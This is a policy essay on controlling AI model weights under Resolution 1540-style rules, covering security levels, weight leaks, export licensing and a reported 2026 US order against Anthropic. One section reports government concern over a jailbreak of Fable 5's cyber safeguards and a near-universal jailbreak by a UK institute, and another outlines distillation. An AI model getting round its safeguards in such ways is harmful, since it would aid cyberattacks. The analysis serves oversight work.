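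The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommended security at about SL2 for a model that could significantly help a poorly resourced group cause mass casualties. It reserved SL3 and SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. A company worried about its competitive position might well rank the risks in that order, but a government implementing the resolution would want at least SL3 for a model that could help cause mass casualties.

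Two sets of public rules now address the security of model weights, but neither sets a required security level. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It asks each signatory to state which attackers its security should stop. These must include outside non-state attackers and insiders. A March 2025 draft had set SL3 or an equivalent as the minimum. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights. Each developer must follow its framework, but the protections it commits to could be weak.

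Any large company that wants to reach SL3 probably can. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's scale from weights to the techniques behind them, which are harder to protect because they are spread over documents, conversations and people's memories. They still think SL3 is likely to be achievable for these techniques within recognisable corporate structures. It should be easier to achieve for weights, which a company can keep in a few places.

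Checking whether a company has reached it is a separate problem. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security, and the respondents ranked protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies seventh in importance. Three of the paper's authors disclose that they work for Irregular, a firm that sells such audits. These authors have an interest in the result, but the ranking came from the respondents. New protocols may also be needed because a FedRAMP assessor would not necessarily know how to test a limit on outgoing data.

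### Known losses

RAND counts one definite leak of a leading model's weights, Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and arguably a second, a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both files ended up on the public internet, apparently without a break-in. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In each case the leak apparently came from someone outside the company who had permission to hold the file, which is a reason to apply any security duty to every holder, not only the developer.

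Other known incidents did not involve the theft of weights. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, but not into the systems where the company builds its models. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. He had ordinary insider access, and prosecutors said he meant to use the material to benefit companies in China.

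This short list is weak evidence that thefts are rare. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of had never become public. A company that detected a theft would also have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the law does not always require it to disclose the theft. SB 53 requires developers to report unauthorised access to weights only if it results in death or injury. By then someone may have been using the stolen model for months. The European code is better on this point because it asks signatories to report a serious breach, including the loss of weights, within five days.

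A state that took the duty to secure weights seriously would require reports of any suspected theft, even if it had harmed no one. Reporting would take little effort and would give regulators a better idea of which defences fail.

### Hardware that keeps the weights locked

Encryption normally stops protecting weights once a machine decrypts them to run the model, because the machine's administrators can then read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a sealed area of the chip, which some chips already have. The chip encrypts anything that leaves this area. Before releasing the decryption key, the developer can require cryptographic proof of what the chip is and what code it is running.

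Confidential computing would let a cloud company run the model without its engineers being able to read the file, so they would not have to be trusted with it. The engineer with a portable drive in the previous section would have taken home useless data. RAND's specialists disagreed about much of SL4 and SL5, but they overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next big step.

In mid-2024 RAND described confidential computing as feasible in the near term but not ready for production, and progress since then has been partial. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) report in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the computer's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so the AI chip does not control its own protection. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from what they promise to resist. That may be tolerable for a data centre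 with good guards, but it is a much bigger weakness if the developer is worried about the people with physical access.

Respondents to Gekker and colleagues' survey ranked confidential computing fourth in importance and a tamper-proof module built specifically to hold weights eighth. The module has not yet been designed. Chips take years to design, so a government that wanted such hardware to be standard by 2030 would have to tell manufacturers soon.

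### What SL5 would take

RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was not yet possible. Thiergart and colleagues lead the main public effort to make it possible, a non-profit task force founded in March 2025. Security staff from leading laboratories have contributed. The task force thanks Anthropic's deputy security chief and OpenAI's security chief, among others, though this does not mean that they endorse the result. It wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

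Its draft assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. To keep such an attacker out, the developer would cut its research network off from the internet completely. Inside that network, the weights would sit in smaller enclaves, each within a single building, where machines could run only code the developer had tested and signed. A physical limit on bandwidth would stop the weights from leaving through the network even if every other defence had failed. Larger transfers would require encrypted drives.

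The buildings would follow US government standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence, including shielding against stray radio signals. Anyone without the highest of five clearances would need an escort, and those with it would still work in pairs. The authors doubt that private vetting can ever be good enough, and raise the possibility of new legal powers or government help.

The estimates of time are more definite than those of cost. Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on measures that a developer must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips, and RAND describes the burden mainly as lost convenience and slower work. The largest cost may be lost sales. A network with no outside connection cannot serve the public, and RAND says that supporting models in commercial use at SL5 needs more research. A developer could keep its most dangerous model on such a network for its own scientists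 to use, but could not sell access in the normal way.

This fits the purpose of the draft, whose main example is a laboratory close to automating AI research, but it is poorly suited to a weapons-capable model on general sale. For a specialised biological model with a few dozen legitimate users, however, working on an isolated network might be a tolerable inconvenience.

### If a top state service could still get in

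Sceptics say that no company can keep out the intelligence service of a major power, so a duty to protect weights would promise something that nobody can deliver. They may be right about what companies can do. The opinions RAND collected ranged from the view that SL3 would stop everyone to the view that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Gekker and colleagues also write that no company can meet the threat from states on its own.

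Under a regime modelled on Resolution 1540, security for model weights can still be worth requiring even if it cannot stop the most capable attackers. Nuclear regulators have dealt with the same problem for decades by specifying a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that a plant must be able to withstand. Operators have to stop thieves and saboteurs who fit that description. They are not expected to repel a foreign army, but their guards are still considered worthwhile.

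The states at the top of RAND's scale would gain the least from a stolen model for making these weapons. Most already have the scientists, and some train leading models of their own. A theft by one of them could do great harm in other ways, such as by giving away a commercial or military lead, but would add little to the number of groups able to make a nerve agent.

North Korea is a harder case. RAND cites an allegation that the country spends the equivalent of $400 million to $800 million on cyber operations. It has nuclear weapons but no leading AI company, and it has sold missile technology abroad. It could use a stolen model in its own weapons programmes or sell it, and preventing the theft would probably require security closer to SL4. Non-state actors are easier to stop, but that only partly answers the objection, because some of the states most likely to misuse or pass on a weapons-capable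 model are also good at theft.

A sensible duty could require every holder of listed weights to withstand the attackers in SL3, including its own staff. If testing showed that a model could help experts develop new weapons, and so be useful to a state programme, the holder would have to meet SL4. The government would share intelligence about threats and help with vetting, because companies cannot do either well alone. SL5 could remain voluntary until someone has shown that it works.

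The duty would have to cover weights held at home as well as exported copies, and small holders would struggle to meet it. A university laboratory with a listed genome model may have ten staff and no security team, and could not reach SL3 by itself. The easiest solution would be to let it keep the weights at an approved data centre and work on them through a narrow interface. Ideally, public funds would cover this, because a laboratory facing a large bill might be tempted not to report its model.

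## Licensing the transfer of weights abroad

Developers sometimes have to move weights out of a secure site, because they run models near their customers and some customers want a copy on their own machines. Paragraph 3(d) of Resolution 1540 would require a state to control such transfers when they cross a border. The diffusion rule of January 2025 is the most detailed licensing scheme for weights so far. BIS promised a replacement when it stopped enforcing the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The regulation that repealed the rule in November 2026 deleted the entry for weights.

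### A licence for every destination

The rule started by requiring a licence for every destination, including close allies. BIS argued that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips, and that weights were even easier to pass on. It also argued that one mistake could be permanent, because a terrorist organisation that obtained the weights of an advanced model might keep access to all its capabilities indefinitely.

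The Bureau of Industry and Security then sorted recipients by where they were headquartered. It listed 19 favoured destinations: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, ten EU countries, Norway, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. If the recipient or its ultimate parent was headquartered anywhere else, the application faced a presumption of denial: officials would refuse it unless the applicant gave them a good reason not to.

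The explanation published with the rule instead applied the presumption of denial to destinations outside the list and a presumption of approval to those on it. An American company that needed a licence to send weights to its own office in Brazil would have faced a presumption of denial under the explanation but not under the regulation. The regulation would normally prevail, but a careful exporter would have asked first.

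Companies from the 19 destinations usually did not have to apply for a licence. A licence exception, a standing permission for exporters who meet its conditions, let these companies receive weights almost anywhere if they stored the weights securely. The exception did not cover Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. Companies that received chips under the same exception had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to outsiders or rent them to companies from other destinations to train listed models. BIS did not require this certification for weights, although weights are much easier to pass on.

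US law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export". Without an exemption, a laboratory in California would have needed a licence for each foreign engineer who could open the file, unless the engineer had permanent residence. The rule exempted "permanent regular employees" of companies from the 19 destinations, whatever their nationality. This term, taken from an older provision, covers people employed for at least a year and some long-term contractors. The laboratory would not have needed a licence for a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff, but might have needed one for a visiting student on a six-month project.

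The exemption probably helped American developers a great deal, because they employ many foreign researchers. It also left them to decide which of their own staff to trust, since the rule's vetting conditions did not apply to weights kept in the United States.

Cloud companies posed another problem, because they can train a model for a customer without exporting anything themselves. For example, a Singaporean firm's American subsidiary could rent a cluster in Virginia, receive the finished weights there and send them to Singapore. BIS responded with a "red flag", a published warning sign that an exporter ignores at its own legal risk. The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. The red flag did not require the company to refuse the job or check later whether the customer had told the truth.

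BIS would have had time to examine each application for weights closely. It expected about 800 extra submissions from the whole rule, including those for chips, and Mondaq (2025) reports that BIS did not believe any existing model met the threshold for weights.

### How US law reached models trained abroad

Developers could easily have avoided a control on American weights alone by training their models in another country. The diffusion rule therefore included a foreign direct product rule for weights. Such rules apply US export law to items made abroad with the help of American technology.

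US law already covered most advanced chips made in places such as Taiwan, because their manufacturers depend on American software and equipment. Under the diffusion rule, a data centre counted as a "plant" and the chips as a "major component" of it, so US law also covered the weights of any listed model produced there.

Some weights subject to US law could be transferred without a licence. A French company that trained a model in France could use the exception to move the weights to Germany, for example. But few closed-weight models would have escaped the rule, according to *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn that calls the rule's scope "breathtaking". BIS reasoned that training a model with more than 10^26 operations required advanced chips, nearly all of which depended on American technology.

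Other governments objected mainly to the chip limits and to their own place in the ranking. The list of 19 left out 17 of the EU's 27 members, and one of them, Cyprus, was in the same group as China because of a US arms embargo. Gibson Dunn notes that Israel, Singapore and some NATO members were also outside the list. On the day of the announcement, two European commissioners said they were concerned about restrictions on chip exports to some member states. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls. No government seems to have protested specifically about foreign weights, perhaps because the rule did not yet affect any.

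The legal objection to this kind of claim goes back at least to 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop companies in Europe from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality, and that the United States could not use them as grounds for regulating companies in Europe. France and Britain ordered companies to fulfil their contracts, and Washington withdrew the measures that November.

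The same objection would apply to weights. Under paragraph 3(d), each government is to control exports from its own territory, whereas a foreign direct product rule lets one government license exports from other countries. Such a rule can cover gaps while other governments have no controls, but it is a poor way to persuade them to adopt their own.

### Three transfers under the rule

In the first transfer, an American developer wants to copy a listed model to its own servers in Japan. This is an export, so it needs a licence or an exception. The exception is available because the recipient is the developer's own branch or subsidiary, with a parent in the United States, so the developer does not have to apply for a licence. The regulation required secure storage for any weights moved under the exception. A summary on Mondaq described that condition as applying only outside the 19 destinations,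 so a developer that relied on it might have thought that weights in Japan did not need secure storage.

Suppose the same developer wants to give a copy to a customer in Mumbai. If the customer is an Indian bank, no exception applies and the licence application faces a presumption of denial, however secure the bank's servers are. If the customer is the Indian subsidiary of a German bank, the developer can send the file without a licence to a facility that meets the storage conditions. The outcomes would differ even if both banks used the same data centre and it met those conditions. The Indian bank could still have used the model as an online service, which the rule did not restrict.

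Under the rule, an Indian data-centre company could have gained validated status, which required a security review and an arrangement between the US and Indian governments. Its chip allowance would then have reached 5.064 billion units of processing performance in 2027, equivalent to about 320,000 Nvidia H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security would still have barred the company from keeping a listed model's weights at its own facility in India, and from training a listed model there without further permission.

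In the third transfer, a firm headquartered in Abu Dhabi has trained a closed-weight model there with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips, and wants to copy the weights to its own servers in Kenya. No American company is involved, but the chips were subject to US law, so the weights are too, and sending them to Kenya is a "re-export". The firm is not from one of the 19 destinations, so it cannot use the exception. It would need a US licence, and its application would face a presumption of denial.

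Yet the firm could sell the weights to a French company without a licence if the buyer stored them securely, because the exception depended on who received the weights. It could also send them to the United States, because only a transfer between two foreign countries counts as a re-export. The weights would then need a licence or an exception to leave the United States.

BIS probably would not have found out about the copy in Kenya. The chips used to produce the weights cannot be identified from the weights themselves. Gibson Dunn says that BIS's use of foreign direct product rules has arguably far outpaced its ability to enforce them abroad, and doubts whether foreign developers would learn of the new claim of jurisdiction or accept US licensing.

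Such rules have worked against companies with a lot to lose in the United States. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than 7 million hard drives in breach of an earlier rule of this kind. A firm in Abu Dhabi that relied on American chips might have complied for fear of losing them.

### What paragraph 3(d) would mean for a file

Paragraph 3(d) lists the stages of a physical shipment. Goods leave one country, may pass through a second, change ships in a third and arrive in a fourth, where the buyer may resell them. Each government along the way can inspect the goods at a port or airport. A weight file crosses the same borders, but some of these stages have no useful equivalent for it.

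Transit controls are the hardest to apply to weights, because a network splits the file into packets and the countries they cross may see only encrypted traffic. US regulations treat an item that passes through one country on its way to another as an export to its final destination. Since 2016 they have excluded technology sent or stored under end-to-end encryption from the definition of an export, unless someone deliberately stores it in an arms-embargoed country or Russia. Giving someone abroad the key can still require a licence. This approach is sensible for weights because a state can regulate the people who hold the keys, but can do little about packets in a cable.

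Goods are trans-shipped when they move from one vessel to another at a hub. The nearest equivalent for model weights is storage on a server in an intermediate country, such as when a developer uploads the weights to storage in Singapore and a customer in another country downloads them. Singapore would then have a company and a building to inspect. An implementing law could reasonably exempt networks that only carry the file and require a licence whenever someone stores a usable copy in the country.

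A recipient can re-export weights and still keep them, so a licence has to name a destination and also limit further copying. The diffusion rule required new permission for each re-export, but a regulator would have had to rely on the recipient's own logs to detect one.

Paragraph 3(c) of Resolution 1540 requires states to police brokers. A broker of weights might introduce a dishonest engineer to a buyer, or sell stolen login details, without ever handling the file. The diffusion rule's warning to cloud companies would not have applied to such a person. A government would need to make it an offence to arrange an unlicensed transfer, wherever the weights were.

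Paragraph 3(d) also covers the financing and transport of a shipment. Banks check trade finance against invoices and shipping papers, but a payment for weights could look like any other software payment, and a theft may involve no payment at all. Network operators, which would carry the weights, can't usefully inspect encrypted traffic. Financing checks would be more useful when a suspicious buyer rents or buys the chips to run a large model, because that transaction produces an invoice.

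End-user controls remain, and a licensing system for weights would have to rely mostly on them. The exporter of a machine tool can obtain a signed promise about its use, and an official can visit a year later to see whether the tool is still there. Such a visit would not reveal that a file had been copied, so for weights, checks before the transfer matter much more than checks after it. The diffusion rule provided for few checks before transfer for companies from favoured countries.

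Existing US law is closer to what paragraph 3(d) requires. Exporters need a licence for any item subject to export law, listed or not, if they know it will help someone make or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Neither the diffusion rule nor its repeal changed this. But the requirement depends on the exporter knowing the intended use, and a weapons maker would presumably lie about it.

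### Enforcement against electronic transfers

Governments have long had the legal power to control technology sent electronically, but how well they enforce those controls is hard to measure. Customs officers have nothing to seize when technology is sent by email or download, and undetected transfers don't appear in the statistics. The known cases do show how such transfers come to light.

The German software company SAP is probably the most useful example. In 2021 the US Justice Department said that SAP and its partners had released American software, upgrades and patches to users in Iran more than 20,000 times between 2010 and 2017. SAP had learned from internal audits that it was not checking the locations of people who downloaded its products. It reported the violations itself, cooperated with investigators and paid more than $8 million.

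In that case, a large company with lawyers and audits let thousands of prohibited transfers happen over more than seven years. A government can tolerate some such transfers of business software, but a single download of a weapons-capable model's weights would have been enough to defeat the purpose of the control.

A restricted buyer's identity can be hidden, as it was in sales by Cadence, an American company that makes chip-design tools. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales of hardware, software and technology to a Chinese military university that was under US restrictions. Staff at its Chinese subsidiary had dealt with the university under another name. The sales began in 2015, a decade before the penalty.

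Individuals also face prosecution. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, received a four-year prison sentence in 2009 over controlled data from an Air Force drone project. He had given graduate students from China and Iran access to the data and taken some of it to China. The current statute allows up to 20 years in prison for deliberate violations of dual-use controls.

Weights would be easier to police than most technology in that only a few companies hold the most capable models, and moving terabytes leaves more traces than emailing a drawing. Licensing would probably influence where those companies put their data centres and which customers they gave copies to. It would do little to stop an insider or a hacker, because neither would apply for a licence.

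### Sorting by country when the threat is a group

The diffusion rule and Resolution 1540 both refer to terrorists, but the rule's main aim was to keep advanced models from China and other arms-embargoed countries. The location of a company's headquarters is a reasonable guide to which government can pressure it, but it is much less useful for finding a terrorist group, which can set up a company almost anywhere.

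Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, used front companies to buy chemicals and equipment. It also owned a sheep station in Australia, where it appears to have tested sarin. Japan and Australia were among the 19 destinations. A similar group's front company in Tokyo could have received weights without BIS seeing an application, although it would have needed a willing developer and a facility with vetted staff. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to an Indian public vaccine institute, even one with excellent security.

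The rule also did not cover transfers inside the United States. Under it, a developer in California could have sold a listed model to a company in Texas without a licence or any check on the buyer. Paragraph 3(d) has the same limit because it concerns exports, so a government would have to regulate domestic buyers under the duty to secure the weights.

Sorting by country still helps somewhat against non-state actors, because a group can divert weights more easily where the government has no relevant laws or does not enforce them. BIS chose the 19 destinations partly because their governments had measures to prevent diversion, which is a good reason under Resolution 1540. BIS also required an environment in which firms would use AI to advance the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. A country could fail to meet this second requirement even if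 it guarded weights well.

### Kim's argument about the end user

Before the diffusion rule appeared, the non-proliferation researcher Hyuk Kim argued in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI would push controls under the resolution towards rivalry between states. His article, published in *1540 Compass*, a journal about the resolution, starts from the four things that licensing officials usually consider: what the item can do, where it is going, what the buyer says it is for, and who the buyer is. Kim argues that AI makes the first three less informative.

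AI is a set of techniques used in almost every industry, so it is hard to decide which items to control. Kim gives the example of a 2020 American control on software for analysing satellite and aerial imagery. One criterion was that the software used a deep convolutional neural network, a common method of recognising images. Companies, including ride-hailing services, objected that this criterion merely described a widely used technique.

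Officials can rely less on the buyer's stated purpose because the buyer can retrain the model. Kim cites a study in which researchers adapted a surveillance model trained on ordinary daytime images to infrared images for use at night. They needed only the new images, not the original data. A buyer could similarly turn a civilian drone's recognition software into a targeting system. The destination also matters less because software can be sent over networks and a buyer can rent the necessary chips in another country.

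The licensing authority also has to assess the buyer. Kim writes that governments can agree about well-known terrorist organisations, but that their views of who else is dangerous depend on their own security and foreign policy. If a foreign ministry dominates the licensing process, it may refuse a transfer to a laboratory because of that laboratory's government. That government will see the refusal as a judgement on itself, and the target of the resolution will gradually shift from non-state actors to states. Some governments already worried in the 2004 debates that others might use the resolution against them.

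The diffusion rule supports much of Kim's argument. It made licensing depend mainly on who the end user was, and it judged end users largely by nationality. His argument is weaker as an account of what must happen, because the political trouble came from judging a company by where it was headquartered instead of investigating the company itself.

Officials could ask every applicant, wherever it is based, who controls it, who would have access to the weights, whether its security is good enough, and why it needs its own copy when it could use the model online. The last question is useful because the answer is hard to fake. A hospital that only wants answers to medical questions does not need the weights, whatever use it declares.

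Kim's first point also matters less for the weights of a particular model than for AI as a whole. A control list cannot usefully cover everything that "uses a neural network", but it can name a model that a government laboratory has found to be weapons-capable. Such a list would be short, and few organisations would have a good reason to hold a copy of a listed model, so officials could examine each organisation individually. Retraining would also matter less, because the model would already be dangerous before anyone retrained it.

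Governments could agree in advance on the questions they ask applicants, and give reasons when they refuse a licence. They might do this through the Australia Group, although China and Russia would want a forum that included them. States would still disagree about some answers, but an applicant refused for poor security, unlike one refused for its nationality, could fix the problem and apply again.

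This approach works better for commercial buyers than for a state laboratory in a rival country, where the end user is the government and the evidence against it may be secret. The United States is unlikely to license a weapons-capable model to an Iranian state institute however well it answers the questions, and Iran would call the refusal political. Paragraph 3 does not limit export controls to non-state actors, so the refusal would be consistent with the resolution's text. Kim's worry about losing other states' support would still apply, but to far fewer cases than under a rule that presumed against every company outside 19 destinations.

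## Deciding whether remote access counts as an export

An applicant who cannot get a licence for a model's weights can often still use the model through the developer's online service, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. A government that adds weights to its export control list therefore has to decide whether to control only transfers of the weights or also use of the model from abroad.

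Export law has traditionally controlled the movement of items and the release of technology to foreigners, and someone who queries a model remotely never sees its weights. But if the safeguards fail, a foreigner with an account can get much the same help from a weapons-capable model as someone who has stolen the weights.

### Where each government drew the line

The diffusion rule controlled the file of model weights but not online use of the model. This followed BIS's usual reading of the law. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions ever since, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq.

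China's draft catalogue makes a similar distinction in more detail. Foreign customers could use a model above its thresholds through a programming interface, website, app or hosted software without a licence. Putting the model on servers abroad would be an export, even if the Chinese developer ran the servers itself. The proposal includes automatic licensing for servers the provider owns. In trade law, automatic licensing usually means officials approve every complete application, so the ministry would learn where the copies were but would rarely block one.

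The distinction between owned and rented servers makes sense for weights. If a Chinese developer ran its model on its own servers in Frankfurt, its staff would control the file, whereas on rented servers the provider's engineers might be able to copy it. But thieves can also break into a developer's own building, so a government worried about weapons would do better to approve a transfer automatically only if the site met a security standard.

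The US order to Anthropic of June 2026 went much further than either text.

| Act | Diffusion rule | China's draft | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the weights to a foreign customer | Licence, unless an exception applied | Licence | Licence |
| Copying them to the developer's own servers abroad | Licence, unless an exception applied | Automatic licensing proposed | Licence |
| Letting a foreign customer use the model online | No licence | No licence | Licence |

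### The order of 12 June

On Friday 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring the company to get a licence before any foreign person could use either model. US regulations let BIS impose a licence requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, without publishing a rule. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the requirement applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The requirement was the same for Britain, Japan and the other destinations that the diffusion rule had favoured as it was for China.

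9to5Mac reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. It could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone. An online service typically knows a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, none of which proves nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have left a Canadian living in Texas with access and cut off an American on holiday in Spain.

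On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted by Tech Policy Press, that lifted the licence requirement for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter applied only to Mythos 5, so the more capable model came back first, for more than 100 American institutions, while Fable 5 remained unavailable to the general public. On the same day, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without a comparable order.

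Anthropic announced on 30 June that Commerce had lifted the controls on both models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 no longer needed a licence but remained limited to approved American organisations. Anthropic wrote that it was coordinating with the government about giving access to more partners in the US and abroad.

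The government dropped the requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic added safeguards that redirect blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic claims that testers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong". If the testers did rate the old safeguards that highly, it is unclear why the department needed to act so abruptly. The remedy that ended the dispute did not depend on nationality, since the new safeguards apply to Americans and foreigners alike.

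### What set off the order

Commerce never published the letter of 12 June, and most of what the public knows about the department's reasons is second-hand. A US official confirmed that the department had sent it. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from doing certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

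The accounts of who raised the alarm are weaker. News Anyway's *Legion Lawsuit Over Anthropic Models Tests US Export Control Power* (2026) repeats a Forbes article that cites the Wall Street Journal and Semafor. In this account, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy told officials that his researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information useful for cyberattacks. News Anyway also repeats a suggestion that the concern came from Britain, where the government's AI safety institute had reported progress towards a jailbreak of Fable 5 that would work on any request.

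In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) mentions a security researcher who saw the underlying work and called it defensive research rather than a "jailbreak". He also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with the company.

These accounts all concern hacking or rivalry with China, and none mentions nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The order is therefore a precedent for the method of control, but it is little evidence of how the US government would treat a model that could help with those weapons.

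### Whether export law allowed it

The letter reportedly cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries.

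An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls the use of section 744.22 odd, because that section concerns a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order covered nearly every foreigner in the world. The letter also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would serve. An online account can pass from a Norwegian to a Russian in seconds, and a government could cite this to defend the order's scope, but the same reasoning would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost any online product.

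Section 4817 looks like the stronger ground because it allows an interim control imposed by informing one person that a licence is required. But it applies to technologies that an interagency process has identified. S&P Global (2026) reports that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He may have meant that earlier work had already identified the technology, but the public record does not settle this.

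Both grounds also apply only if there was an export. Mayer Brown's lawyers write on Mondaq that Commerce had never treated access to a model as an export, and that the letter departed from the three advisory opinions without withdrawing them. They add that US law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and that the letter named no such item. Congress was meanwhile considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote use of controlled items. BIS probably would not have needed the bill if it already had that power.

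The essay in the Harvard Law Review suggests a further defence, based on the exception for published software. Whether it would work depends on what the government thought it was controlling. Anthropic had never published the weights, but it had opened Fable 5 to the public, so if the controlled item was the service, the company could at least argue that it was already available to anyone. But the exception normally requires that people be free to pass the software on, and a customer with an account cannot pass on the model.

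No court ruled on any of this. Legion, a Californian legal software company, sued on 23 June because the order had cut off its developers in Canada. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* quotes Legion's complaint that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained". Legion dropped the case after Commerce lifted the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*.

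Commerce has not turned the order into a general rule either. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish technical criteria in a temporary category of the control list, so that every developer would know which models worried the government. BIS has apparently not done so. A future administration could send a similar letter, and its recipient would have no court judgment to rely on.

### The November rule on rented computing power

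BIS's next step on remote access dealt mainly with chips. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in data centres in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of such chips.

The rule of 19 November 2026 covers advanced chips going to any data centre outside the United States. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million units of processing performance to companies headquartered in Macau or in 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. That is the performance of 758 Nvidia H100s. If the data centre refuses to say enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows. Data centres that already serve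 such companies above the threshold have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence.

Starting from the chips gave BIS a firmer legal footing than it had in June. A chip is a listed item that someone ships across a border, so BIS can attach conditions to the shipment. BIS also treats a later change in who uses the chips as a new transfer that needs permission. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still doubts that BIS has the authority for all of this. The Remote Access Security Act has not become law, and BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology.

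The rule does affect the use of models indirectly. Suppose a data centre in Japan rents 1,000 H100s to an Australian firm, which uses them to run a model for a company in Shanghai without sending any weights to China. According to Holland & Knight, BIS counts computing power as provided "for" a Chinese company when an intermediary uses it to train models for that company or supply models to it. The chip supplier would therefore need a licence if it knew about the arrangement. The rule would not apply if the Australian firm rented the same chips in Virginia, because chips installed in the United States have not been exported.

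BIS had used chip licences to control weights before. In January 2026 it began considering exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. An article in the National Law Review reports that one condition was that cloud companies commit not to transfer weights trained on the chips. Because the licence is for the hardware, BIS can set such a condition without deciding whether weights are a controlled item.

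The rule addresses large training projects by companies from rival states, and its threshold of 758 H100s is too high to matter much to a terrorist group. A model with 2 trillion parameters can run on about 30 H100s, one twenty-fifth of the threshold. Specialised biology models can also be trained below the threshold. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 757 H100s could train a genome model the size of Evo 2 in about 12 weeks. The rule also depends only on where a company is based, so a group with a front company in Portugal could rent as many chips as it could pay for.

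### Copying a model through its answers

A user can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In a process called distillation, the user asks the model a very large number of questions, saves the answers and trains another model to give similar ones. The new model has its own weights and behaves somewhat like the original on the kinds of question the user asked. Developers also use distillation to make small, cheap versions of their own models.

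Limits on outgoing data do little to prevent this. A million answers of 500 tokens each come to about 2 gigabytes of text, a thousandth the size of a 2-terabyte weight file. At the slowest rate that would have failed the diffusion rule's six-month test, sending them would take less than five hours. Developers have to look for suspicious patterns of use instead, such as many accounts sending similar questions in bulk. Checking users' nationality would not help much, because a copier can open accounts through people or companies in other countries.

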